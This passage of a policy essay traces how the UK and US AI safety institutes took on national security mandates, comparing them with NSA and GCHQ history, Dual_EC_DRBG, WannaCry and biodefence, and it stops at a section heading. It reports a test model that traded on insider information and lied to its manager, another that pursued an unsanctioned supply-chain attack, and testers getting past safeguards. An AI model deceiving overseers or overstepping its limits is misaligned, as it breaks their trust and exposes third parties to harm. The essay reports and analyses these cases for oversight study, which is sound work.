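# Frontier AI risk as national security work in the UK and US since 2024

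## The two institutes and the risks they test for

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, a small technical body to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and gave them national security mandates, so work on catastrophic AI risk became national security work.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The same press release excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus, which is hard to reconcile with his promise because the institute had studied bias from the start.

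The UK institute has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The centre was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The terms "the UK institute" and "the US centre" are used here for all periods, regardless of the official names at the time.

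### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes whenever developers release stronger ones. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes a similar definition from the declaration that governments signed at the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories warned that people could misuse frontier models on purpose and that the models could depart from what humans intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

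Biological and chemical misuse means using a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. For example, a beginner whose laboratory procedure keeps failing could describe the failure to a chatbot and get advice on fixing it, whereas a search engine could only find the textbook. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what someone can do with their existing knowledge and tools. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that, in early tests, language models gave users broadly the same information as web search in many cases, though in some their coaching offered something extra. The models were also wrong so often that they could leave a novice worse off. But they were improving quickly, with accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rising from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

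Cyber misuse means using a model to break into computers or networks. Someone with little training might ask a model to find a flaw in a company's web server and then write a program to exploit it. The UK institute and Trail of Bits, a security firm, divided a cyberattack into tasks and had experts judge how well models did each one. They concluded that the models of 2023 might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The study had no control group of people working without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly.

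Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, built a small example for the Bletchley summit. A language model managed a fictional company's share portfolio and was told that insider trading was illegal. Simulated colleagues then warned it that the company might go bankrupt and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and it often gave a false answer when its simulated manager asked about inside information. Because this was a single contrived scenario, the UK institute drew no conclusion from it about how often models would behave this way in real use. A more recent case arose without such staging. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Mythos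 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) during a test.

Misuse involves an enemy, which is the kind of threat intelligence agencies are used to. Loss of control can happen without a hostile person. So can most harms to society, such as bias, manipulation, emotional dependence and job loss, which usually spread through ordinary use by people with no bad intent.

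### The two bodies in 2023 and 2024

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced that April. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

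The evaluations were to cover four areas: capabilities useful to attackers, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and societal impacts. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The definition of "AI safety" was equally broad, covering any deliberate or accidental harm from AI, at any scale from one person to the whole world. "AI security" meant only protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. By the time the institute adopted "Security" in its name in 2025, the word had come to mean something closer to national security and crime.

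Staff did some modest early work on societal harms. In one study, they invented profiles of teenagers, varied the sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a language model to recommend a career. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the latter case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined to lead the research on societal harms.

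The Biden administration announced the US centre a day before the British launch, in the same week as the president's executive order on AI. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts". *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also includes algorithmic discrimination and privacy in the remit. Loss of control was another concern. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo named Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on aligning AI with human intentions, as head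 of AI safety.

Britain committed far more money than the US. The government had invested an initial £100 million in the Taskforce, and it promised the institute the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10% in the same year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's advocacy memo *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). The UK AI Safety Institute also had more staff. By early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The US centre had around a dozen staff that October, according to Araujo and colleagues.

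Neither institute could force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The leading companies had pledged access to the British Taskforce, and the UK institute hoped to inherit that pledge. The US institute had more formal agreements with two firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed memoranda in August 2024 giving it access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Voluntary access did lead to tests. *Our First Year*, by the UK institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies taking part. Ilott and Leung also welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing.

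From the start, the UK's AI Security Institute kept its methods confidential so that nobody could tailor a model to the tests, and it planned to release only a selection of results. Its first results, published in May 2024, covered models already available to the public. The institute declined to identify them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. That same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was questioning the value of such evaluations.

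National security was also part of the work well before 2025. British ministers had argued in the founding paper that only governments could run some tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. In November 2024 the US centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and ten Department of Energy national laboratories. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, therefore had a point when he said at the renaming that its focus had been on security from the start. The new mandates changed the balance of a programme that already combined security with other work, so any loss must be in that other work.

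### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In a joint pre-deployment evaluation, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They published a detailed technical account that November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Far stronger models have since replaced that model, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the account explains the procedure unusually clearly.

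Anthropic first gave both teams access for a limited period. The teams ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a broken tool. They fixed what they found, ran the full tests, and reviewed the results. Anthropic received the initial findings before the release. The practice round is meant to keep testers from underestimating the model, because they do not have the months that users will have to learn how to get the most out of it.

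In many tasks the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a log of everything done so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action. The program turns the proposal into a command, runs it inside an isolated virtual computer and adds the output to the log. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches the step limit.

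The hacking tasks were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The UK institute used 47 of these challenges and had developed 32 of them privately, partly to reduce the chance that the answers were in the model's training data. Experts graded each task by the skill it required. On a few tasks that the model failed, a human tester gave hints or stepped in to find out how much help the model needed.

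Both teams scored these challenges by Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts. On 14 tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years' professional experience, the new Claude solved five (36%) and the best comparison model four (29%). The teams calculated the standard error as the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which gives about 13 percentage points for five successes in 14. The seven-point gap is therefore little evidence of a real difference. On the US centre's 40 public challenges, the new Claude solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model 14 (35%).

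For biology, the US centre used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. The model did much worse than human experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. With access to bioinformatics software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The testers wanted further studies with people working in a laboratory, since multiple-choice scores are only a preliminary sign of how much a model would help them. The UK institute withheld its biology findings.

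The third part of the test measured how well the model could develop software and improve other AI models. This is relevant to loss of control because British ministers had named AI that builds more powerful AI as something to track. In the last part, both teams attacked the model's safeguards and could routinely get past the versions they tested, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Neither institute said whether the model was safe to release.

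The joint test did not cover harms to society. The UK institute still counted impacts on society among its areas of testing that month, but the work that the two governments chose to do together and publish had already narrowed three months before the UK renamed its institute.

### What securitisation theory predicts

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a political science theory of what happens when a government moves an issue into the field of security. In this theory, people make an issue a security matter by what they say. A speaker with authority, often a government, declares that something of value faces a threat to its existence and asks for extraordinary measures to protect it. This is a securitising move. The issue becomes securitised, whether or not the threat is real, when the audience accepts the claim and tolerates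 a break with the normal rules, such as secrecy or powers that would otherwise need long debate.

Treating an issue as a security matter brings it priority, money and speed, but limits open argument. Officials gain more control over who sees the evidence and who takes part in the decision, and critics can look careless about the danger. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde therefore regard securitisation in general as a failure of ordinary politics, and would prefer issues to return to ordinary politics in the long run. They accept that it can still be the better choice in a particular case, for instance to win attention for a neglected environmental problem. They also note that where a threat persists, states build permanent bureaucracies around it, and nobody has to argue for its urgency again.

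Securitisation theory fits the two AI bodies imperfectly. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary in 2023, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding paper, but the organisation that followed was a civilian research body with a broad remit. The new mandates of 2025 brought different priorities and closer security partners but no emergency powers, so they fall short of securitisation in the theory's strict sense. The theory is still useful for its predictions that money and access to models should grow, publication should shrink, and work on harms with no enemy behind them should suffer most. Loss of control is a hard case for the theory because it has no enemy behind it but could still be catastrophic.

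### How to tell whether work continued

Checking those predictions means comparing each kind of work with 2024 separately: biological and chemical testing, cyber testing, loss of control, harms to society, and cooperation between governments. Each comparison covers staff, money, access to models, results and publication. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute gave its funding as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100, over four times the number in early 2024. These totals don't show whether the institute closed any of its teams as it grew.

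A lack of published results is weak evidence that testing has stopped, since the joint account never included the British biology findings of 2024. The work may also have continued at another agency, perhaps with less access for outsiders. The two institutes' current disclosure should be compared with their practice in 2024, when the UK institute was already withholding methods and results, because neither institute ever met a standard of full disclosure.

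It is harder to establish what caused the changes in the institutes' work than to show what stayed the same. AI models became much more capable over the same two years, and that alone would have pushed both governments towards more cyber testing and more caution about publishing. Comparing the two countries helps a little. Both moved to a security mandate within about four months of each other, so that move cannot fully explain the later differences in their work.

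## Cybersecurity inside intelligence agencies, 1987 to 2023

Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and break into foreign computers. Their staff know a great deal about how systems fail, so the American and British governments have also made the agencies responsible for protecting systems at home. The two jobs conflict when an agency finds a weakness that it could either exploit or help to fix. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have faced this problem for decades. Much of the American history took place at NIST, which now houses the US centre.

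### NIST writes the standards and the NSA advises

In 1984 the Reagan administration issued a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems. Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the director, later wrote in a memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and cut the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, out of the work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and quotes it in its *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

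Congress took back the civilian part of the job with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988. The Act required the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST later that year, to write security standards for federal computers holding sensitive but unclassified information. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines where it judged them suitable. The NSA also got a seat on a 13-member advisory board, and federal agencies had to send their security plans to both the Bureau and the NSA for comment.

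That independence was weaker in practice. In a 1989 memorandum, NIST and the NSA agreed that a joint working group would review NIST's security techniques before NIST made them public. If the two agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until the disagreement was resolved. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the memorandum for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He thought that if the agencies had read this clause as giving the NSA a veto, the veto would have been inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. The agencies dropped the clause in 2010 but kept the joint review before publication.

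In the 1970s, the NSA's advice had already both strengthened and weakened the Data Encryption Standard, which NIST's predecessor was preparing. The NSA suggested changes to the cipher's internal tables that protected it against a form of attack academic researchers discovered only years later. It also argued for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try. Felten knew of no technical reason for the shorter key.

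### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on secret keys that an attacker cannot guess. Computers make these keys with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a secret number, called its state, into a long stream of bits that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream and any keys made from it.

Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA contributed, was one of four generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number gives another point, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator multiplies P by its current state and takes the x-coordinate of the result as its new state, s. It then multiplies Q by s, drops the first 16 bits of that point's x-coordinate and outputs the rest.

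Suppose whoever chose the two points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From a single output, that person can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next state. The person can then calculate everything the generator will produce, while the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d.

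Researchers pointed out this possibility in 2005, while a finance-industry standards committee that included NIST and the NSA was still working on the generator. The NSA had supplied P and Q, and NIST did not ask for evidence that it had picked them at random. A second warning came in early 2006 from two independent studies, one by Gjøsteen and the other by Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, which the cr.yp.to blog (2014) cites as clear proof that the output was not random enough. Dropping more bits would have fixed that bias. It would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of values to try. According to Felten, the NSA maintained that the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this.

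NIST added a method for generating other points, but it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to pass its validation programme. NIST staff later explained that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and that they had thought a trapdoor unlikely. When the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the matter in a 2007 column, NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

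In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, which by then was in more than 50 validated products. Nobody has published the number d, so the case for a deliberate trapdoor rests on inference. Felten considered a trapdoor "highly likely", and it is hard to disagree given the known weakness, the unexplained origin of the points and a programme with exactly this aim.

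NIST then asked its advisory committee for a review, which ran from February to July 2014 (Kelsey, 2015). Felten, one of seven outside experts the committee consulted, concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and deferred extensively to the NSA. He attributed this partly to NIST having no experts in elliptic curves when it made the decision. A NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard should contain an algorithm that could have one.

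Nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting of the review's experts, and the NSA was vetting its correspondence with NIST before the experts could read it. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology still recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, make sure it could reject NSA advice, and seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA where the requirement hindered NIST's work. NIST completed its revised procedures in March 2016.

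Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer on the panel, thought that few people had used the generator, so the direct damage might be small. But he wrote, in remarks quoted in Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable" because every other standard NIST had developed with the NSA now needed checking.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

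An agency probably planted the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. Far more often, agencies find accidental flaws in other people's software. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, and it can be valuable to spies until someone fixes it.

Since 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure for these cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The original charter, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), was a secret document that became public only after a lawsuit. It applied to flaws that the government or its contractors discovered and to those that companies or foreign allies reported. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the process works:

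1. The agency that finds the flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. Within one business day the secretariat notifies the other members, which include the CIA, the NSA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
3. Members have five days to say whether disclosure or secrecy would affect their own operations, whether offensive or defensive. The agency that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case.
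4. If the members cannot agree, they vote.
5. If they choose disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If they choose secrecy, they look at the flaw again every year.
6. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the members have one business day to reconsider.

The board can also compromise, for instance by warning only selected organisations or restricting how agencies use the flaw. Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, but they must tell the board's chair about it.

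For the first few years the process existed mostly on paper. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only its own.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had argued internally about whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. If they were right, the NSA made its early decisions about the flaw alone, at a time when no other agency took part in reviews. The government has not disclosed whether the full board ever considered the flaw.

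In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The Washington Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and a month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself to other unpatched machines. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea.

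WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The fullest official account of its effects on the health service in England is *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other local services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 had mostly shut down systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,500. Five hospitals had to divert some emergency patients. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch the program off that evening.

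The government later estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost output and £73 million in IT work, according to Digital Health's *Government puts cost of WannaCry to NHS at £92m* (2018). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no significant change in activity across all trusts.

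The NSA is only partly to blame for this. Most of the infected NHS devices ran a version of Windows for which Microsoft had already issued a patch, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent out critical alerts in March and April. It had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all 88 failed, but it had no power to make them act. But a patch issued in 2012 would have had years instead of two months to reach those machines, and the attackers would have had to find another way in. The annual review weighs the value of a flaw against the risk that someone else will discover it, and EternalBlue showed that there is also a risk of an agency losing the finished exploit.

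That November, the White House published a new charter amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the government's hoarding of exploits. The charter put the National Security Council in charge and made disclosure the default unless there was an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security reason to keep a flaw secret. Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review.

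Outsiders still can't check that figure. The only public count is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It gives 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. It omits how many flaws the board considered and how many it kept secret. The law also requires the number that vendors later patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

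AI is now adding to the workload. In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the process must change because of the number of flaws AI is about to uncover.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

Britain went further than the US by putting its public cybersecurity body inside a spy agency, GCHQ. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in a speech there in November 2015. He complained that companies faced an "alphabet soup" of agencies and did not know whom to call. He also argued that the country's scarce expertise was already at GCHQ. The NCSC opened in October 2016, combining GCHQ's information security arm with the national computer emergency response team and the cyber work of the body that protected critical infrastructure.

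The arrangement gave the NCSC's staff access to secret intelligence about attackers, which a civilian agency would have struggled to get. They could remove the sources and publish the rest as warnings. In December 2017, for example, the Foreign Office cited the NCSC's assessment when it blamed WannaCry on the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

The NCSC also published much more than its parent agency, GCHQ, had. It issued technical guidance, alerts and annual reviews, the first of which recorded 590 significant incidents in a year. In 2018 it released data on its automated defences, which included a service that asked hosting companies to take down fraudulent websites. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites had fallen from a little over 5% to about 3% in under 18 months. The NCSC could not show that the service had caused all of the fall, but it published enough detail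 for outsiders to debate the cause.

In November 2018 GCHQ and the NCSC published their own equities process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws. A panel of technical experts reviews each flaw first, and a board that includes members from other departments considers cases the panel cannot agree on. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee above them and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. Reviewers start from the assumption that a flaw should be disclosed, and consider whether it can be fixed, how much intelligence it would yield and who would be exposed if it were left unfixed. As in the US, some flaws are exempt, including those that allies have already assessed and shared.

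The British process gives the head of the defensive side more formal authority than anyone has in the US process, where the agencies that use flaws can outvote those that want them fixed. But the British official works for GCHQ. An independent commissioner oversees the British process, and GCHQ does not publish how many flaws it keeps secret.

Some evidence suggests that the defenders win some arguments. In May 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let a program spread between computers much as WannaCry did. In January 2020 the NSA reported another serious Windows flaw and, unusually, allowed Microsoft to name it as the source. The agencies chose to make these cases public, so they reveal little about other cases.

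### The Huawei reports

The most open testing that GCHQ oversaw in this period concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei set up an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, as a condition of supplying British networks. Huawei paid for it, while staff with British security clearance examined the company's source code and products. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, whose chair was a senior GCHQ official and later the head of the NCSC. The board published an annual report from 2015 to 2021.

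The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the evaluators could not confirm that the source code they inspected produced the software running in British networks. In 2019 it reported that the evaluators had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year, and that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems from the previous report. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with publicly known flaws. The NCSC put the defects down to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

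These reports gave the public a frank technical judgement on a named company's products without listing flaws that attackers could use. They did not decide policy, and in January 2020 ministers still allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. Ministers reversed this decision in July, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it had been using and the NCSC advised that it could no longer manage the risk.

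### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

In these cases, an agency's missions conflicted because it could gain from a weakness. The same conflict applies to tests of hacking ability, since a model that can break into networks is useful to the NSA or GCHQ as well as dangerous to the public. It applies less well to biological weapons, where a signals intelligence agency has no obvious reason to want a model's safeguards to fail. It is also hard to see what any agency would gain from a model that nobody can control.

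Disclosure also works differently for AI risks than for software flaws. A software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the patch, so it only needs to stay secret until then. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot be patched, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. This strengthens the case for withholding some results permanently, but it does not justify withholding overall judgements like those the Huawei board published every year.

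Outside cryptographers caught the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had to publish the algorithm for people to use it. Outsiders usually have neither a frontier AI model's weights nor the government's tests, so they are much less likely to notice if an institute has deferred to the wrong adviser.

The institutional parallel is also closer in the US than in the UK. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whereas the UK institute is part of a civilian department. The US centre is, as before, a small team at NIST working beside a much larger NSA. The 1987 Act allowed NIST to reject the NSA's advice on security standards, but in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST had no specialist who could tell when to do so.

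## Biodefence inside defence and security agencies, 2001 to 2023

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Until then the Pentagon had accounted for more than half of US spending on defence against biological weapons. Congress now paid the health department to prepare for an attack as well, and in November 2002 it created a Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took on part of the work. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. If the FBI was right, the attack came from within the biodefence programme that the government expanded in response. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

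### Where the money went

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, added up federal spending on preventing and defending against biological attack, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Defense | Health and Human Services | Homeland Security and its predecessor | All agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 734 | 324 | 40 | 1,327 |
| 2002 | 1,046 | 2,980 | 85 | 4,970 |
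| 2003 | 1,053 | 4,035 | 119 | 5,604 |
| 2004 | 1,246 | 3,704 | 1,038 | 7,206 |

The total peaked at $9.5 billion in 2005, according to the Center's figures. About $2.5 billion of that was for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against weapons of mass destruction. Spending then settled at between $6 billion and $7 billion a year. *Avoiding the Plague*, from the defence think tank CSBA, used a wider count and put the 2007 figure at about $8 billion, some 330% above the pre-September 2001 level after adjusting for inflation.

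The health department received 57% of the $48.3 billion in biodefence funding that the Center counted for 2001 to 2008. The Pentagon received 21%, and DHS received 6%, excluding BioShield. Less than 2% went to preventing anyone from acquiring biological weapons.

At first this money strengthened ordinary public health work. A January 2002 law provided $1.1 billion for disease surveillance, hospital capacity and other preparations. Many of the roughly 2,000 American public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began to offer a round-the-clock service, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories in three countries. But the book calls this a brief surge. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the main federal programme for preparing hospitals shrank consistently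 between 2003 and 2018. Preparedness funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also fell between 2011 and 2020.

Drug development did better. In 2006 Congress set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund treatments for attacks and pandemics. BARDA spent $959 million on new antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Hospitals need those drugs even when there is no attack. BioShield had added 11 products to the national emergency stockpile by the time *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* was published. That paper puts spending on civilian biodefence research since 2001 at around $79 billion.

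By 2017 the US government was spending about $12.9 billion a year on health security, broadly defined to include nuclear and chemical threats. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that 13% of this went specifically to bioterrorism and 10% to pandemic flu and emerging diseases. More than half paid for general preparedness. Securitisation theory predicts that threats with no enemy behind them will get lower priority, and these shares only weakly support that prediction. Watson and Watson also found that no federal office tracked the total. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports no known quantitative assessment of how much the spending had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

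### Secret defence work and the failed verification protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and possessing biological weapons but allows defensive research. It has no system of inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have made countries declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The US rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, some weeks before the anthrax letters, and the negotiations ended. According to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, the US was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol.

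The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in a speech reprinted in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He argued that factories that can make chemical weapons have recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could switch to weapons work. The US alone had thousands of such sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He also said that the US had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and so the most secrets to lose. He called the risk of declaring all of that work "truly unbearable".

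Six weeks later The New York Times revealed some of the work. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) describes three projects. The Pentagon had built a small production plant from commercial parts to learn how easily others could do so, and had run it only with harmless substitutes. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain reported from Russia and test the American vaccine against it.

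Members of the convention are supposed to report their defensive research every year. Raymond Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist, said in The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* that such work was legal if a country did it openly and reported it, and that the US had done neither. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led the Federation of American Scientists' work on the subject, thought the CIA's bomb broke the convention in any case. The White House maintained that all three projects complied.

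Secrecy was one of the stated reasons the US rejected the protocol, but nobody has shown that it was the decisive one. Officials had known since May that the newspaper was working on the story, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. A Pentagon spokesperson denied any connection between the projects and the rejection, but said in the same answer that the protocol's foremost fault was that it "would make it very hard to do biodefense". However, American negotiators had been making the argument about unverifiable laboratories since 1995, and it would have been just as strong without any secret projects.

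The projects also made other countries' programmes harder to judge. A European official told Brugger that governments elsewhere would now find it easier to pass off questionable work as defence. The hardest work to judge is "threat assessment", in which defenders make or test something dangerous to find out what an enemy could do. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area in which such work is hard to tell from weapons development. DHS opened a centre for this work in Maryland, and CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) attributes the controversy over the research partly to a lack of public information about how officials choose it and scientists carry it out.

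Okutani (2007), in *Structuring Biodefense*, argued from the history of the American programme that secrecy also makes defences worse. The secret military programme of 1941 to 1969 produced a stockpile of weapons but few medical defences, whereas the army's unclassified medical programme after 1969 improved vaccines and treatments. This comparison does not settle the question, because the earlier programme existed mainly to make weapons and would probably have produced few vaccines even if it had been open. Still, three decades of published work at the army's laboratory showed that effective biodefence did not need blanket secrecy.

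### How the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment calculated risk

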